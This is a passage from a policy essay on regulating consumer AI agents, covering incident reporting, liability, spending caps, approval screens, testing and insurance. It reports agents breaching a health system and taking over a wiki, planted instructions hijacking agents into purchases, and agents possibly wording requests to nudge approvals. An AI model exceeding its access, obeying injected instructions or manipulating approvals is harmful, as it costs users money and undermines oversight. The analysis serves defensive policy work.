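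If a law had required OpenAI to report the breach within five days of discovering it, Australia would have heard by 17 August, 24 days sooner than it did. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. A deadline that starts on discovery can also give a company a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found this one by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a reporting rule also needs to require monitoring. Governments need a staffed contact point to receive the reports.

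OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. His government accepted 18 recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one of them is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government plans to legislate in 2027, so this near miss could lead to safeguards before agents cause serious losses.

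### Whether the reporting laws cover consumers

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Covers a mistaken $400 purchase? | Covers near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply them, mostly from December 2027 | 2 to 15 days | Almost certainly not | No |
| EU code for the most powerful models | Developers that signed it | 2 to 15 days | Probably not | Only as background to a serious incident |
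| California | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | A few, such as a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way |
| New York | Similar developers, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No | Few |

Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The high-risk list covers uses such as education and the administration of justice. The reporting duty in the European Commission's *Article 73* applies only to high-risk systems, so the developer of a shopping agent would usually not be subject to it.

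A separate duty to report serious incidents covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how developers can comply, with deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to property. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. One shopper's loss of $400 would probably not count as serious harm to property, but an attack that took $400 from each of 50,000 people might.

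Privacy failures are more likely to count as serious incidents under the EU AI Act, because the Act also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, these breaches are the only incidents that would have to be reported under the Act for high-risk AI in financial services. Europe's data protection law separately gives companies 72 hours to report many leaks of personal data. A regulator might therefore learn that an agent had exposed a user's bank records, but not that it had wasted the user's money.

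The code defines a near miss but calls for data on near misses only when they help explain a serious incident that happened. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, though the Act's duties still apply to any Meta model that is powerful enough.

California's law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report of the incident but would not say when.

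### Why companies might stay quiet

A company that reports its failures gives lawyers evidence and journalists a story, and it may look worse than a competitor that never checks for them. OpenAI's 19 reports don't show that its agents are more dangerous than Meta's, because Meta has published no comparable list.

Aviation encourages reporting by protecting the person who reports. The European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is weaker than a promise to waive penalties. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Confidentiality may persuade some companies to share more. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes two cases that companies shared anonymously, but that is a small number, and most of the public reports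 it used came from only two companies.

Secrecy has a drawback for consumers, who would not have known to check Muse's access to their notifications if every report had gone to a confidential inbox. Companies could publish totals and keep the details confidential. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats anonymity and what happens after a report as separate choices, so a government could combine them this way.

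For personal agents, the totals could be simple: how many purchases users disputed, how much money they lost and recovered, and how often the agent nearly caused serious harm. Investigators would need more detail, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep logs of what an agent did and details of the tools it used. Without these records, an investigator may have only the agent's own account, which is weak evidence.

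### When liability works and when it needs help

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for harm afterwards with setting safety rules beforehand. Liability works better when businesses know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts act only when something goes wrong. Rules work better when a business could not afford to pay for the harm it caused, or when its victims probably would not sue. Shavell thought most serious risks call for some of both.

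| Party | What it knows about the risk | Can it pay? | Will it face a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's developer | Most about the software, and it holds the logs | Meta can; a small company might not | Seldom, because $400 isn't worth a lawsuit |
| Bank or card issuer | The payment, but not what the user asked for | Yes | Often, because complaining is free |
| Shop | What it advertised and delivered | Usually, but a fake shop disappears | Often, through chargebacks |
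| User | What they wanted | Only up to their savings | No claim needed; the money is already gone |

The table suggests that liability alone would work fairly well on banks and honest shops. It would work badly on developers, who could prevent the most harm, unless victims had an easier way to claim than going to court.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters who pays for the losses. An agent has a million users, and each year planted instructions trick it into making 2,000 bad purchases of $300 each, for a total loss of $600,000. Each party could help reduce that loss.

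| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Compare each purchase with the user's request | $100,000 | $480,000 |
| Bank | Review the agent's payments by hand | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Shops | Ask buyers to confirm unusual orders | $250,000 | $120,000 |
| Users | Spend five minutes a year checking, worth $1.25 each | $1,250,000 | $360,000 |

Only the developer's precaution saves more than it costs. If the bank has to cover the losses, it will refund the $600,000 and change nothing, because its own precaution would cost more than it saved. If users bear the losses, each can expect to lose 60 cents a year and has no reason to spend $1.25 worth of time on checking. If the developer has to pay, it will add the check, and the total cost will drop to $220,000, made up of $100,000 for the check and $120,000 in remaining losses.

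If only one victim in six makes a claim, the developer expects to pay $100,000 a year without the check. The check would cost $100,000 and save it $80,000, so the developer does nothing. This is Shavell's point about victims who don't sue. The bank could refund the customer and then recover the money from the developer, much as British banks recover half of each scam refund from the bank that received the payment. Complaining to a bank is free, so more victims would do it. The bank could also negotiate this arrangement with the developer by contract, which a million separate users can't do.

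Some laws are moving towards holding developers liable. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously. From 9 December 2026, EU countries are due to apply a new product liability law that treats software as a product. If defective software destroys personal data, a consumer can claim without proving that the developer was careless. A developer could therefore be liable if its agent deleted someone's family photos, but probably not if it booked the wrong hotel, because the law doesn't cover purely financial losses. In Australia, Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* advises businesses that use autonomous purchasing agents to prepare for possible new duties under consumer law.

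The biggest problem is that some users would blame the agent for purchases they only regretted. A developer that had to pay for all of these might stop its agent from buying anything unusual, much as early online shops turned away honest customers. Refunds could be limited to purchases that clearly break a recorded instruction, such as a price limit the user signed. A small deduction from each refund, like the £100 that British banks may keep when they refund scam victims, would discourage trivial claims. In the first year of those scam refunds, there was no sign that customers became much more careless, though few knew about the rule.

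### Defaults and the limits of asking for approval

Defaults protect people who never open the settings menu, and the simplest is a spending cap. If a fault in an agent affects 10,000 people before the developer can switch it off, a cap of $200 a week limits their total losses to $2 million in the first week, whatever the cause. The software must enforce the cap, because a model can lose an instruction, as OpenClaw lost Yue's.

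Earlier products offer some evidence that safeguards work better when they are on by default. Criminals may have avoided iPhones because users had to confirm every text an app sent. Windows' ransomware protection, which was off by default, probably did little.

Approval screens are less reliable than caps because many people don't read them. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues watched people install apps and found that only 17% paid attention to the list of permissions. In a separate survey, only 3% correctly answered every question about what the permissions meant.

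The design of warnings seems to affect whether people heed them. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption but only 33% of Firefox's. One possible reason is that Firefox remembered sites the user had already accepted, so it repeated fewer warnings.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Some users probably read each request and agreed with it, so the figure doesn't show how many approved requests without reading them. A better test would be to mix harmless but obviously wrong requests in with the real ones and count how many users refuse them.

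Making people watch the agent doesn't solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues studied 22 agent systems, some of which require the user to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as a bank's. They warn that users may become complacent or distracted, as drivers do when a car mostly steers itself. An agent might also learn to word its requests in ways that nudge people into agreeing.

It makes sense, then, for an agent to ask the user for approval only before acts that are hard to reverse, such as paying a new payee, deleting files or giving out a home address. For other acts, the agent could tell the user what it is about to do and leave time to cancel, such as a minute for an email and an hour for an order. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have reason to suspect fraud.

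Companies currently choose these defaults themselves. Muse asks before each purchase but offers "Allow Always" for messages, and Duet refuses to make bank transfers. Feng and colleagues want regulators to require such protections so that developers can't later remove them for convenience or because of competition. They suggest starting with the protections developers have the least reason to offer. Stop buttons are popular even without a requirement, but few companies tell users whether the isolated environment an agent runs in is still secure.

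Delays and spending caps will annoy people. An hour's wait could make someone miss a cheap flight, and a $200 cap would block most laptop purchases. Users should be able to raise the cap for one purchase without removing it permanently. Some will remove it anyway, but criminals would then have to find those users instead of robbing everyone.

### Tests and standards

Testing before sale can catch ordinary errors such as misread prices. It is less good at predicting attacks, because an agent that resists known attacks can still be easy to hijack with new ones. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, reported tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of attempts, while the strongest new attack the testers developed for that model succeeded in 81%.

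Governments had mostly published voluntary guidance by late 2026.

- **United States.** NIST asked for evidence on securing agents in January 2026 and started a programme to develop standards for them the next month. It is also working on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they have permission to do.
- **European Union.** Technical standards for high-risk AI are late, which helped push the legal duties back to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Most personal agents may fall outside them in any case.
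- **United Kingdom.** A voluntary code on the security of AI systems, published in January 2025, became the basis of a European technical specification. Britain has otherwise relied on existing regulators to oversee AI where people use it, and Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, call for updated law on agents.
- **Singapore.** A framework for agents, published in January 2026, tells organisations to limit what an agent can reach and to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible acts. It also warns that people may trust agents too much.

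Earlier standards have a mixed record. Europe's identity checks seem to have reduced card fraud, but hardly anyone used SET.

Standards also age quickly. Consumers might trust a certificate based on last year's attacks, and criminals might use it to learn which attacks to avoid. Testers could reduce this problem by testing agents again after release with new attacks. They could also assume that an attacker has already fooled the model, then measure how much money the attacker can take and how much private data the agent reveals. That result would stay useful for longer, because it depends on the caps and permissions around the model. Feng and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes check whether the controls on the user's screen work. For example, a tester could tell an agent to stop while it is deleting emails, then count how many more it deletes.

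### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurers have a reason to find out what causes the losses they pay for. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring American boilers in 1866 and sent inspectors to examine them, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. Cyber-insurers demanded offline backups, but only after many ransomware claims.

Many insurers' first response to AI has been to limit what they cover. Verisk has offered standard exclusions since January 2026, the broadest of which removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if generative AI caused them. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. These policies protect businesses, so a consumer would notice an exclusion only if an uninsured developer couldn't pay a claim.

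A few specialists do sell cover. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, first assesses an AI system's performance and can pay out if it later falls well below the assessed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a security and safety standard for agents, and links insurance to passing an audit against it. This is the anticipatory kind of insurance, but it is aimed at businesses that deploy agents. There are also no published loss figures to show whether audited agents do less harm.

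American Express's protection against incorrect purchases by AI agents is closer to what consumers need. It works like a small insurance policy with the premium hidden in the card's fees, so the company will soon have claims data that no regulator has.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering AI agents. They can predict roughly how many of 10,000 houses will burn down in a year because most fires are unrelated. But 10,000 copies of an agent share the same model, so one fault could affect them all on the same day. If each copy has a 1% chance of causing a $300 loss in a given year, the insurer expects to pay an average of $30,000 a year, whether or not the losses are related. If the losses are independent, it will pay close to that amount nearly every year. If they all happen together, it will pay nothing in most years and $3 million in a bad one. Insurers can cap the total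 they pay for one event, but victims of a large failure would then not be fully covered.

### What the measures would cost

Even a short delay is expensive when many people use an agent. If ten million people each spend ten seconds a day on an extra approval, they lose about 28,000 hours a day. At $15 an hour, that comes to about $150 million a year, so the approval would have to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile. Asking once a month instead would cost about $5 million a year. This is another reason to use caps for small purchases and save approvals for serious ones.

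Meta can afford auditors, lawyers and refunds more easily than a company with 20 employees can, so strict rules could leave consumers with only two or three agents to choose from. A fault in any one of them would then affect more people. Orrick reports that the EU has extended simplified paperwork and lower penalty caps to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue. The EU's new product liability law also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business. But a small developer's agent can empty a bank account just as Meta's can, so it would be better to simplify the developer's paperwork than to relax the spending cap on its agent.

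Rules can also target the wrong threat. SSL protected card numbers from eavesdroppers while thieves stole them from databases. The AI reporting laws in California and New York might similarly miss thousands of small losses because they focus on catastrophes. This risk is greater for detailed standards than for caps and refunds, which work whatever caused the loss, so lawmakers should set dates for reviewing the standards.

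### Which measures have the best evidence

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liability for whoever can prevent the loss | Scam losses fell after British banks had to refund victims, most sharply at the banks with the worst records | Nobody has tried it on agent developers |
| 2 | Safe defaults | A cap limits losses whatever their cause | No loss figures from agents; approval screens are much weaker than caps |
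| 3 | Incident reporting | Airlines learn of hazards before they cause a crash | Nobody has isolated its effect on accidents |
| 4 | Testing and standards | Testers find weaknesses before release | Passing a test says little about new attacks |
| 5 | Insurance | Insurers made firms buy protection against ransomware | Its effect on losses is unknown |

Liability ranks above safe defaults because measured losses in Britain fell after a change in who paid for them. It ranks only slightly higher because some of that fall may not have lasted, and a default cap's effect on the largest possible loss can be calculated directly.

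Governments can adopt these measures in any order. Defaults are the quickest to introduce, because Meta or OpenAI could add a spending cap in an update without waiting for anyone else. Liability rules will take longer, and lawmakers will have little evidence to inform their debates until someone counts the losses. Developers could publish monthly totals of disputed purchases and refunds at little cost, and insurers could use these figures to set premiums.
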